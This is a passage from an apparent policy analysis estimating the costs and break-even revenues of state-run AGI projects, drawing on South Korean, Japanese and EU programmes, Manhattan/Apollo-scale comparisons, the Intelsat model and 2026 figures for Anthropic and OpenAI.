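Finding several independent tenants may be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the total. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20%, their compute grows a third faster than the world total, and they have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and the two companies would need an enormous amount of money to reach that share.

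Even a partial move in that direction would leave companies that rent out computing power with two very large customers that could demand lower prices. If one of those customers ran short of money, several of these companies could have unused data centres at the same time. A state AGI project would be renting chips to the developers it was trying to match, which would help them stay ahead.

Rent would also change what a legislature could learn from the project's accounts. A project funded by model sales runs short of money if its models are poor, but one funded by rent can keep going for years with models nobody wants to buy, as long as other developers want its chips.

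## What a national AI project would cost

How much a project has to earn from selling models or computing power depends on how much it spends. On 2026 figures, a follower that trains good models behind the frontier costs roughly $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year before it serves any customers. Matching a leading private developer costs $35 billion to $71 billion. A crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo costs about $165 billion.

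### Followers in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's government started its national model project cheaply in August 2025, with about 200 billion won ($136 million) for five teams led by Korean companies (The Korea Times, 2025). The money pays for chips, data and staff. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* puts the cost of renting 1,000 chips for one team for half a year at 31 billion won, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. That is well above the usual rent for an H100, though the team may have had newer chips. The government planned to drop the weaker teams every six months until two were left in 2027.

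The five teams together received less than a third of what MiniMax alone was spending in a year, so the grant supplemented the companies' own budgets but did not come close to replacing them.

In September 2026 South Korea's science ministry proposed a much larger project. As part of its 2027 budget request, it wants 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) for a model comparable to the world's leading models, according to The Korea Herald. The money would go through a new Future Response Fund, and the ministry has not decided whether to link the project to the existing one (Joo, 2026). The country's entire AI budget for 2026 was 9.9 trillion won, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025).

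The request is more than twenty times the size of the first project, but less than a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Unless the Korean teams find much cheaper methods, the budget looks large enough only to follow frontier developers, although the goal is to be one of them.

Taxpayers may get some of this money back as investors. w.media's *South Korea pouring trillions into its AI infrastructure* describes a 560 billion won investment in Upstage, one of the five team leaders, to help it develop models and sell them to businesses. This includes 100 billion won from a strategic industry fund. If the fund holds shares, it will gain when Upstage does well, but customers will pay Upstage, not the national project.

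Japan is funding a single company, Noetra, whose core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. The industry ministry is giving it 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. That averages about $1.2 billion a year, though nearly two-fifths of the total comes in the first year. The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* reports that the government is raising the money with green transition bonds. Another 44 companies and organisations have also put money into Noetra.

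Noetra wants to build models for robots and factories rather than compete with OpenAI on general-purpose models. It plans a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, due to open in June 2028. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so Noetra needs about 380 racks. At the $9.1 million a rack that Digital Citizen reported, the racks would cost $3.5 billion and the whole site around $5 billion. The grant could pay for one data centre of about a tenth of a gigawatt and leave roughly $1 billion for all other costs over five years.

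The Japanese government doesn't seem to expect to recover much of this cost from users. *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a summary by NEDO, the agency that awards the grant, says Noetra will release its trained models' files within Japan while the project is still running. Japanese companies could then run the models themselves without paying Noetra for access. *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, a Jiji Press report, says the ministry aims to make the model widely available to these companies and help the country catch up with the United States and China. If the plan works, the public's return would come through the profits and taxes of Japanese manufacturers rather than as income to the project.

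### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union expects users to pay for most of its largest AI programme, but it will be selling them computing power rather than models. The EU plans up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, for about €30 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that about €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors.

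Public money for the EU's AI Gigafactories will buy computing time. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender, describes the public funders as an anchor customer, whose guaranteed purchases make it safer for private investors to build. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU will buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that. In earlier guidance, EuroHPC JU said that such payments would run for about five years and include an allowance for the cost of capital, since the builder has to raise the money first. If capital costs 8%, support worth €1 billion on opening day would come to about €1.25 billion in five yearly payments.

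Assuming the same rate of yearly charges as for a gigawatt site, €30 billion of data centres would cost about €6 billion a year before electricity and staff. Public purchases of €10 billion over five years would bring in €2 billion a year, which operators would count as sales but taxpayers would provide. Other customers would have to pay more than €4 billion a year to cover the rest.

The public share isn't secure either. Open Future notes that the EU has committed only €1 billion so far, while another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. The tender was due to close on 12 November 2026, but the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December for one part and 4 February 2027 for the other (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). They extended the second deadline to give member states time to commit funds.

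€30 billion may also be too little. The European Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. But a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would draw about a fifth of a gigawatt and, at Huang's price, would cost around $10 billion, roughly twice as much. The sites would start operating in about the second half of 2028. Even if all seven open at full size with GB200s, together they will have about as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

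Bidders have to show that customers exist, and they can count large foreign technology companies among them. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the companies most able to fill the sites probably include those the EU wants to depend on less.

### Matching a leading private developer

Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending shows what it costs to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's running costs were $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $15.6 billion without its donation-matching charge. OpenAI's were about $23.5 billion, including stock pay. At those rates, a year would cost Anthropic $62 billion without the charge and OpenAI $94 billion. Both companies rent most of their compute, so these figures already include much of what the owners of that compute paid for chips and buildings.

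A state project with no customers would need less than this. In OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, the cost of revenue was 57% of sales. If that ratio held in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $5.7 billion that quarter on serving customers and $17.8 billion, or about $71 billion a year, on everything else.

A gross margin of 60% is a reasonable guess for Anthropic. At that margin, customers would have used about 70% of the company's compute in the third quarter and research the rest. Serving customers would have cost $6.8 billion, leaving $8.8 billion of other costs, or $35 billion a year. Some of those other costs rise with sales, including the commissions Anthropic pays to cloud companies, so $35 billion to $71 billion is probably too high an estimate of fixed costs alone.

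The cost is also rising quickly. Anthropic's running costs rose from $6.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.6 billion in the third. If a legislature had voted in January to match Anthropic's first-quarter rate for a year, its funding would have covered only a little over a third of the third-quarter rate. To keep up, the project would have needed a much larger grant within months, or sales that grew as fast as Anthropic's.

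### A crash programme

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what the United States could build if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA received about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, brings private developers' compute into it and has all the money and political support it needs. They then ask whether the supply of chips or electricity would limit the project.

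They estimate the computing power in two ways. One starts with spending of $244 billion a year for three years, of which 80% goes on hardware. An H100 performs about 22 billion calculations a second for each dollar of its price, and they expect chips to improve on that by 30% a year. They suppose that the project uses all its chips for a single training run of 100 days, at 40% of their maximum speed, with a simpler number format that doubles the speed:

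0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244bn × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ calculations

The other method uses projected Nvidia sales in the United States. Existing hardware worth $99 billion, plus about $230 billion of new hardware a year, would give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3×10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho settle on 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the training computation of GPT-4. They think this would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

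The chips would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts, which gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. New plants with that capacity would cost around $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips. The government could use emergency powers to have its orders filled first.

The power estimate looks low. The equivalent of 27 million H100s would need nearly 30 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's later figures for the chips in use in 2025. The project's chips would have to be almost four times as efficient on average to need only 7.4 gigawatts. Berg and Ho give other reasons for doubt: a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a sudden government order could raise their price, and developers usually need time for trial runs before they attempt a much larger one.

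Private spending has since passed both historical benchmarks. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, three times the Apollo figure, though some of that spending is abroad or unrelated to AI. Anthropic's contracts alone require it to pay an average of $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, almost as much as the Manhattan Project's peak. If Epoch AI is right that the world's supply of AI chips will triple in 2026, that supply will equal at least 36 million H100s by the end of the year.

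So spending 0.8% of national income would no longer be enough to put a government far ahead. The project would gain more from pooling scattered chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would alone give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The government would still have to rent those chips, buy them or compensate their owners.

Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would total $732 billion. Using the same factors as for a gigawatt site, that works out to about $160 billion a year. Electricity for 7.4 gigawatts would add more than $4 billion a year, bringing the annual cost to roughly $165 billion before staff. A programme at the Manhattan rate would cost half as much, about what a single leading developer now spends. At the Apollo rate, the 100-day run would account for $45 billion of the yearly cost, since the chips would be available for other work on the remaining 265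 days.

### How much each would have to sell

The table assumes a gross margin of 60%, the same as Alder's, so break-even revenue is the fixed cost divided by 0.6.

| Size of project | Fixed cost per year | Cost of serving customers at break-even | Break-even revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | $1.2–3.5bn | $0.8–2.3bn | $2–6bn |
| Match for a leading developer | $35–71bn | $23–47bn | $58–118bn |
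| Crash programme at the Apollo rate | $165bn | $110bn | $275bn |

The follower's range runs from Japan's average yearly grant to South Korea's request for 2027, and all of that money is counted as fixed cost. The crash programme's fixed cost is calculated on the assumption that the programme uses its own chips only for research and rents other chips to serve customers. If it served customers from its own chips, it would need less revenue but would have less compute for research.

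A follower needs the least revenue but may find it hardest to get. MiniMax's sales in 2025 were about $70 million, and a follower would need nearly thirty times that even at the low end of its range. Anthropic's third-quarter sales, $68 billion annualised, fall within the range a leading developer would need. The crash programme would need about two and a half times the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI.

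If the gross margin were 40% instead of 60%, every break-even figure would rise by half. Sales below break-even would still save taxpayers the amount of the gross profit. At a 60% margin, a project with fixed costs of $35 billion and sales of $10 billion would have $6 billion left after serving its customers, and would need a grant of $29 billion.

### Intelsat as a model

Under some proposals, a multinational AGI project would make money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

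Members invested capital and also paid charges for using the satellites. In exchange, they got the service, a return on their capital and free access to the technical information. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment, if their prices and quality were competitive. Votes depended on use, so the United States started with 60.1% of them. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and had already raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money) by selling shares.

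Suppose the members of such a system pay $40 million in charges in a year, of which $15 million covers running costs and $25 million goes back to them as a return on capital. A member that supplied 60% of the capital and accounts for 60% of the use pays $24 million and gets back $15 million. Its net cost is $9 million, or 60% of the running costs. When members' shares of capital match their shares of use, most of what they pay comes back to them. The arrangement makes financial sense if they need the service anyway, as Intelsat's members did for telephone calls and television. An AGI project whose members paid for model access they would not otherwise have bought would still depend on public money.

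Intelsat also had little competition at first, whereas a state AGI project would face strong competitors from its first day. Intelsat's founding agreements ruled out separate regional systems, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules banned price discrimination, it had to do the same in poor countries, where it could have charged much more. The rich countries lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

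Forethought accepts that the comparison has other limits. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, so the United States might refuse to share it. Governments had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled all the rockets, whereas private companies own nearly all the AI chips. COMSAT's $2 billion would pay for only about three weeks of the cheapest project that matches a leading developer.

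A follow-up note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the model into a draft treaty. To limit competition, members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more private developers, charge for model access and divide the profit among its shareholders. It would sell some of its shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, which might be three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

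The note forecasts that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The table divides that sum according to the proposed shareholdings, assuming that countries that only follow the rules get their shares free.

| Shareholder | Share of profit | Contribution to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $578bn |
| Other founding members | 15% | $167bn |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | $256bn |
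| Non-members that keep the rules | 10% | nothing |

The American contribution would be about 1.9% of one year's GDP, more than twice Apollo's share at its peak, though the project could spread it over several years. If the $1 trillion bought a data centre with the same mix of hardware and buildings as the crash programme, the yearly charge would be about $220 billion. The project would have to earn that much after paying the cost of serving its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales are currently about $108 billion a year, before any costs.

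The AGI Forethought has in mind would do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and the market for it could be many times larger than today's AI market. But the members would have to put in most of the money before they knew whether the project could build such a system.

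## How state ownership would change income and costs

The break-even figures for each size of project assume that a state would sell as much as a private developer with equally good models and keep 60% of each sale. It could do better or worse, depending in large part on whether it takes over a leading developer, competes with the existing ones or becomes the only permitted seller.

### Taking over a leading developer

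A government that took over Anthropic would gain a company with sales of $17.0 billion a quarter, but it would have to pay for it. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. In the simplest case in Porcaro (2026), *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, the government pays the full value of every share. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. If the government borrowed that sum at 4%, the interest would be $56 billion a year, more than four-fifths of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter sales. Porcaro argues that the government might pay far less, but even at half the price, the interest would be $28 billion a year, and Anthropic currently makes almost no operating profit to cover it.

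In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Their price would be low by then, but probably because investors no longer expected the models to earn much. The government would get a profitable business at a low price only if investors had overreacted to a temporary problem.

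The new owner would also take on the company's compute commitments. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports from a September draft of the prospectus that Anthropic could not avoid paying about 80% of the $518 billion or more it expected to spend with six partners.

Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two of them, according to Dina. About 47% of that year's sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports. A few companies could therefore greatly reduce revenue if they chose not to depend on a government's model or resell it.

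A state can also take control of a developer without getting any of its income. It might decide what the company builds and who may use it but leave the shares, and so the profits, in private hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

### Competing with private developers

A new state developer would avoid the purchase price but would start without customers. It would probably also push prices down, since Amodei expects any new entrant to lower everyone's margins.

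Suppose a unit of model output sells for $10 and costs $4 to serve. A project with fixed costs of $35 billion, the low end for matching a leading developer, would break even at 5.8 billion units a year. If its entry into the market pushed the price down 20%, to $8, it would have to sell 8.75 billion units, or 50% more, to break even.

The state project would also have to keep up with its competitors. jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the top places on model leaderboards change hands within weeks or even days. A project that needed several months to get approval for a large chip purchase could easily miss the period when it could charge a premium for its model. This is the hardest of the three positions for earning money, but the only one that requires neither a huge purchase nor a ban on private sales.

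### Becoming the only permitted seller

A sole seller would pay for one research programme, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now each pay for their own. At their third-quarter rates, the two companies together sell about $108 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps 60% of its sales after the cost of serving customers and OpenAI keeps 43%, about $58 billion is left. Matching a leading developer costs between $35 billion and $71 billion a year, excluding the cost of serving customers. So a state project that inherited all these customers at today's prices might already break even, although neither company reliably does. This leaves out compensation for the owners of the closed businesses, which could be enormous.

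The project could also raise its prices, for example by 25%. If use of its models then fell by 20%, revenue would stay at $108 billion but the cost of serving customers would drop from $50 billion to $40 billion, leaving the project $10 billion better off. If use fell by 40%, it would be about $7 billion worse off. The increase would help only if use fell by less than about a third.

Whether the project could charge higher prices depends on customers' alternatives. A ban on private sales at home would not bind developers abroad, and customers might decide that some work wasn't worth giving to a model at the higher price. A legislature would probably object, since the businesses paying the higher prices lobby and employ voters in every district. Intelsat had to cut its prices when competitors appeared, and an AI project would have foreign competitors from the start.

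### Where a state could save money

Borrowing at 4% instead of 9% would save about $1.7 billion a year on a one-gigawatt site, or 15% of its yearly cost. But a developer can lose as much by renting part of its capacity at short-term prices.

A state project has no shareholders to pay. This doesn't change the break-even figures, which include no profit. It matters later, because investors who valued a company at $1.4 trillion and wanted an 8% annual return would eventually expect profits of around $112 billion a year. A state project could charge less and only break even. But if the government had bought an existing developer, it would already have paid the shareholders for the profits they expected.

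Priority for land and electricity would mainly save time. Electricity for a gigawatt site costs about $0.6 billion a year, so even free power would reduce the total cost only slightly. But leaving installed chips idle for six months while the site waits for a grid connection would waste about $4.1 billion of their yearly charge, nearly as much as seven years of electricity. A government that could put its own project at the front of the queue would have an advantage over private developers, though this would make them wait longer.

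### Power over rivals

The US government has already shown that it can restrict a leading developer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

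In June the government went further, issuing an export control order that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 12 June the company announced that it had disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The order kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, beginning only days after its general release.

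It is unclear how much these actions cost Anthropic. The company said it could lose billions of dollars (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*), but it was asking for urgent legal relief at the time and had reason to stress the damage. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Sales grew despite the dispute, though they might have grown faster without it.

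If a state used such powers to help its own project, customers who lost access to one private model could switch to another, so restricting a single rival might help OpenAI more than the state. The courts might also intervene. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Judges would presumably scrutinize restrictions more closely if the government owned a competing business.

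### Customers abroad

Eastmoney reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, foreign customers paid about $5.7 billion. Losing half of that revenue would have cut Anthropic's gross profit by about $1.7 billion at a 60% margin, and raised its operating loss from $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

The state project's own government might forbid it to sell to some of those customers. The June order was meant to do this, and Anthropic expects there could be more. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes a warning in the prospectus that future US rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China. Beijing could also restrict access to American models. A private developer can argue against such rules in public or in court, as Anthropic has done, but the managers of a state project would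 have to argue with their own ministers.

Other foreign customers might leave because they did not trust the owner. The best evidence comes from cloud computing. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* reports that Amazon opened a European "sovereign" cloud in January 2026 and that Microsoft began selling systems that governments can run without any outside connection. Companies probably build such products because some foreign buyers are uncomfortable with the ordinary service. But these buyers still chose American suppliers. India, for example, is spending $1.1 billion on a national AI programme but keeps its government platforms on Amazon's cloud.

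Distrust may lead customers to ask for protection more often than it leads them to leave. A state project could not offer the same protection as a private company. Amazon can promise to contest a US government demand for a European customer's data, but an arm of that government can't credibly promise the same.

### Staff, secrecy and low prices

Public pay scales could reduce costs but also make the models worse. Most US civil servants on the general pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, while OpenAI spent $2.6 billion on stock pay in a single quarter. A state project that paid ordinary government salaries would save a lot of money but would probably lose many of its researchers to private developers. The government could instead have a contractor run the project, as at Los Alamos and most of the other US national laboratories. Staff at these laboratories are not civil servants, so their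 employers have more freedom over pay. The project could then recruit researchers by paying roughly what private developers pay, but it would no longer save money on salaries.

Secrecy rules would shrink the pool of recruits further. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). A developer whose foreign researchers may not access its best model has to reorganise its work or do without them. Secrecy could also put off customers, who want to test how a model fails before they build a product on it.

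Businesses and public services would probably press for low prices because they would feel they had already paid for the project through their taxes. Japan has chosen a price of zero, since its state-funded developer, Noetra, is to release its models' files within the country. Even a smaller concession could do a lot of harm, because a 20% discount for domestic users raises break-even sales as much as a 20% price fall caused by competition.

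Low prices for model access can still be a sensible policy if they make a country's companies more productive. But the treasury receives its share of that gain as tax, and only the legislature can allocate that money to the project.

### Free models from abroad

None of the three positions protects a state project from open-weight models, because anyone with suitable computers can run them without the developer's permission. Schneier writes that the best models are basically commodities, and that open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind and give away the kind of model Anthropic and OpenAI sell. jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026.

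A free model limits the price of a better one. For example, a company might use an open-weight model to do a task for $5 in computing costs, but the model fails one time in four, and each failure costs $40 of an employee's time. The task then costs $15 on average, so the company will pay up to $15 for a leading model that never fails. If a new open-weight model fails only one time in ten, the average cost falls to $9, and so does the most that the leading developer can charge, even though its own model hasn't changed.

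Anthropic sold $17.0 billion of access in a quarter while charging several times as much per token as its cheapest competitors. Customers evidently still find enough difference to pay for, so Schneier's description of models as commodities goes too far for the present market. But as the example shows, the free alternative keeps improving, so a project that fell a few months behind would quickly lose income.

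A state could ban open-weight models at home to protect its sales. The ban would be hard to enforce because a company can keep the files on its own computers. If it did work, it would hurt exporters most, since a German engineering firm could use the free model while its American competitor paid the state's price. The ban would not apply abroad, and it would give foreign customers one more reason to choose the free model.

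### When a better model is harder to sell

A developer can also lose sales because its model is too good at something dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company limited it to defensive security work at around 40 organisations (Fortune, 2026). It later extended access to about 150 more through Project Glasswing, the programme that controls who can use the model (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

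A market of 190 organisations is tiny. To earn its third-quarter revenue from them alone, Anthropic would have needed about $90 million from each in three months. Limited access has not led to very high prices. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $40 per million output tokens, less than the $50 that Mythos 5 cost in July.

Anthropic found a way to sell most of what its model could do. In June it put Fable 5 on general sale and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners (Fortune, 2026). The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. The safeguards seem to make very little difference to ordinary customers, and the company gives up sales mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

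About two months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, so the delay used up between a sixth and a third of its expected lead. Anthropic's safeguards also depend on monitoring, so it keeps customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which some businesses will not accept. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter.

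On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and may extend the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

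Anthropic can go on selling its current models during the pause, so the immediate loss is small. The larger loss would come later, if rivals release something better first. Most of its fixed costs continue during the pause. Excluding serving customers and matching employees' donations, Anthropic's costs were roughly $8.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $4 billion for six weeks. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI, which delayed training its own most powerful models in September, have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage against competitors.

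Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a serious accident would hurt sales more than a short delay, or that the company was far enough ahead to stay there despite a short delay, but one morning's share price is too little evidence to tell which.

A state project could have an even shorter sales period, because its armed forces and intelligence agencies might want to keep the most capable version for themselves and would have more say than they do at a private company. If they delayed every general release by four months, and rivals caught up after six, the project would have only two months to sell a leading model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months and recovered about two-fifths of its development cost.

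Depending on sales would also give the project's managers a reason to release models too early. Suppose tests raise doubts about a new model in the last quarter of a year when the project is $3 billion short. Managers who have to cover the shortfall may be tempted to accept the results as good enough, whereas a grant would let them wait for better safeguards. Private developers feel this pressure too, but the government can at least regulate them from outside. In a state project, the government would set the safety rules while relying on the income.

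### Sales to government

The government's own agencies would be the easiest customers for a state project to win, since ministers could tell them to use it. But agencies pay with money appropriated by the legislature, so their purchases would not make the project financially independent of the legislature. If the legislature gives a health ministry $100 million and the ministry spends it on model access, taxpayers have funded the project, as they would have through a direct grant.

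The available sums are small for commercial AI. In July 2025 the US defence department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now makes $200 million in sales in a little over a day. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access to their models for $1, presumably hoping to sell them more later.

The Pentagon's total AI budget is larger. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts it at $13.4 billion for the 2026 financial year, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier. Much of that is for drones and other autonomous machines. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole budget on access to a state project's models, the project would earn less than Anthropic's third-quarter sales. At a 60% margin, it would have about $8 billion left after serving the agencies, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of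 what it costs to match a leading developer.

Dubach argues that government contracts offer AI developers predictable income with political protection, but Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026, within months of falling out with Anthropic, the defence department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models. Anthropic now tells investors that selling to government agencies carries extra risks, including a change in the government's view of the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A state project would be less exposed to such disputes, but a new government might still see it as its predecessor's project and move agencies to other suppliers.

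Sales to foreign governments count as outside income, just as sales to a foreign company do, because the project's own legislature does not supply the money. However, these sales depend on the buyers' trust, and the governments with the most money to spend on AI tend to be trying to build their own.

To judge whether a project could manage without public money, a legislature would have to exclude sales to its own government. Suppose a project has fixed costs of $35 billion and sales of $60 billion, including $10 billion to its own government's agencies. At a 60% margin, it has $36 billion left after serving customers and appears to make a $1 billion profit. Without the agencies, it has $30 billion left and is $5 billion short. If the agencies would otherwise have paid a private developer the same price, taxpayers are no worse off. But the $10 billion is spread across dozens of departmental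 budgets, so a legislature would find it much harder to trace and cut than a single grant.

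## How capable the models would have to be

A legislature can use simple arithmetic to work out how much revenue a project would need from customers outside its own government. It is much harder to estimate how capable the models must be before those customers will pay that much.

### The revenue a project needs

As with Alder, break-even revenue is fixed cost divided by gross margin. If a project spends a share *s* of its revenue on serving customers, its gross margin is 1 − *s*. With a yearly fixed cost of *F*, the revenue *R* that it needs is

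*R* = *F* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Nolan puts Anthropic's total operating expenses for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.5 billion. If serving customers took 40% of its $17.0 billion revenue, or $6.8 billion, its other costs were $10.7 billion. With 60% of revenue left to cover those costs, it would have needed revenue of $10.7 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $17.8 billion, to break even. Its actual revenue was 5% lower.

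The project has to count the full yearly cost of its chips, including those that serve customers. A gigawatt of computing capacity costs its owner about $10.9 billion a year. If customers pay $27 billion for what it produces, serving them takes 40% of revenue. A project that counted only the electricity, at $0.6 billion, would put that share at 2% and badly underestimate the revenue it needed.

OpenAI's serving share was 57% in 2025. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that he estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44%, which implies a serving share of 56%. His estimate predates the prospectus and now looks too pessimistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs for all purposes, including research, were only 48% of revenue, so its serving share must have been lower than that unless it had large serving costs besides compute. A share of 40% therefore seems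 reasonable for a leader that charges high prices, and 60% for a developer with lower prices or many free users.

| Yearly fixed cost | What it might pay for | Break-even revenue if serving takes 40% | Break-even revenue if serving takes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5bn | South Korea's request for 2027 | $6bn | $9bn |
| $10bn | About a gigawatt of research chips, before staff | $17bn | $25bn |
| $35bn | Matching Anthropic | $58bn | $88bn |
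| $71bn | Matching OpenAI | $118bn | $178bn |
| $165bn | A crash programme at the Apollo rate | $275bn | $413bn |

Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $80 billion in October 2026 was enough for the first two rows, and for the third if serving takes 40%. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Their combined revenue of about $130 billion would reach the lower figure for matching OpenAI, though neither company's alone would. It would have to more than double to pay for the crash programme.

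### Revenue and capability since 2024

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

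GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

| | Anthropic's annualised revenue | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Time horizon of a leading model |
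|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1bn | – | about ½–1 hour |
| Summer 2025 | $5.5bn | $12bn | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) |
| End of 2025 | $9bn | $20bn | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Early April 2026 | $30bn | $24bn | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Autumn 2026 | $80bn | $50bn | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

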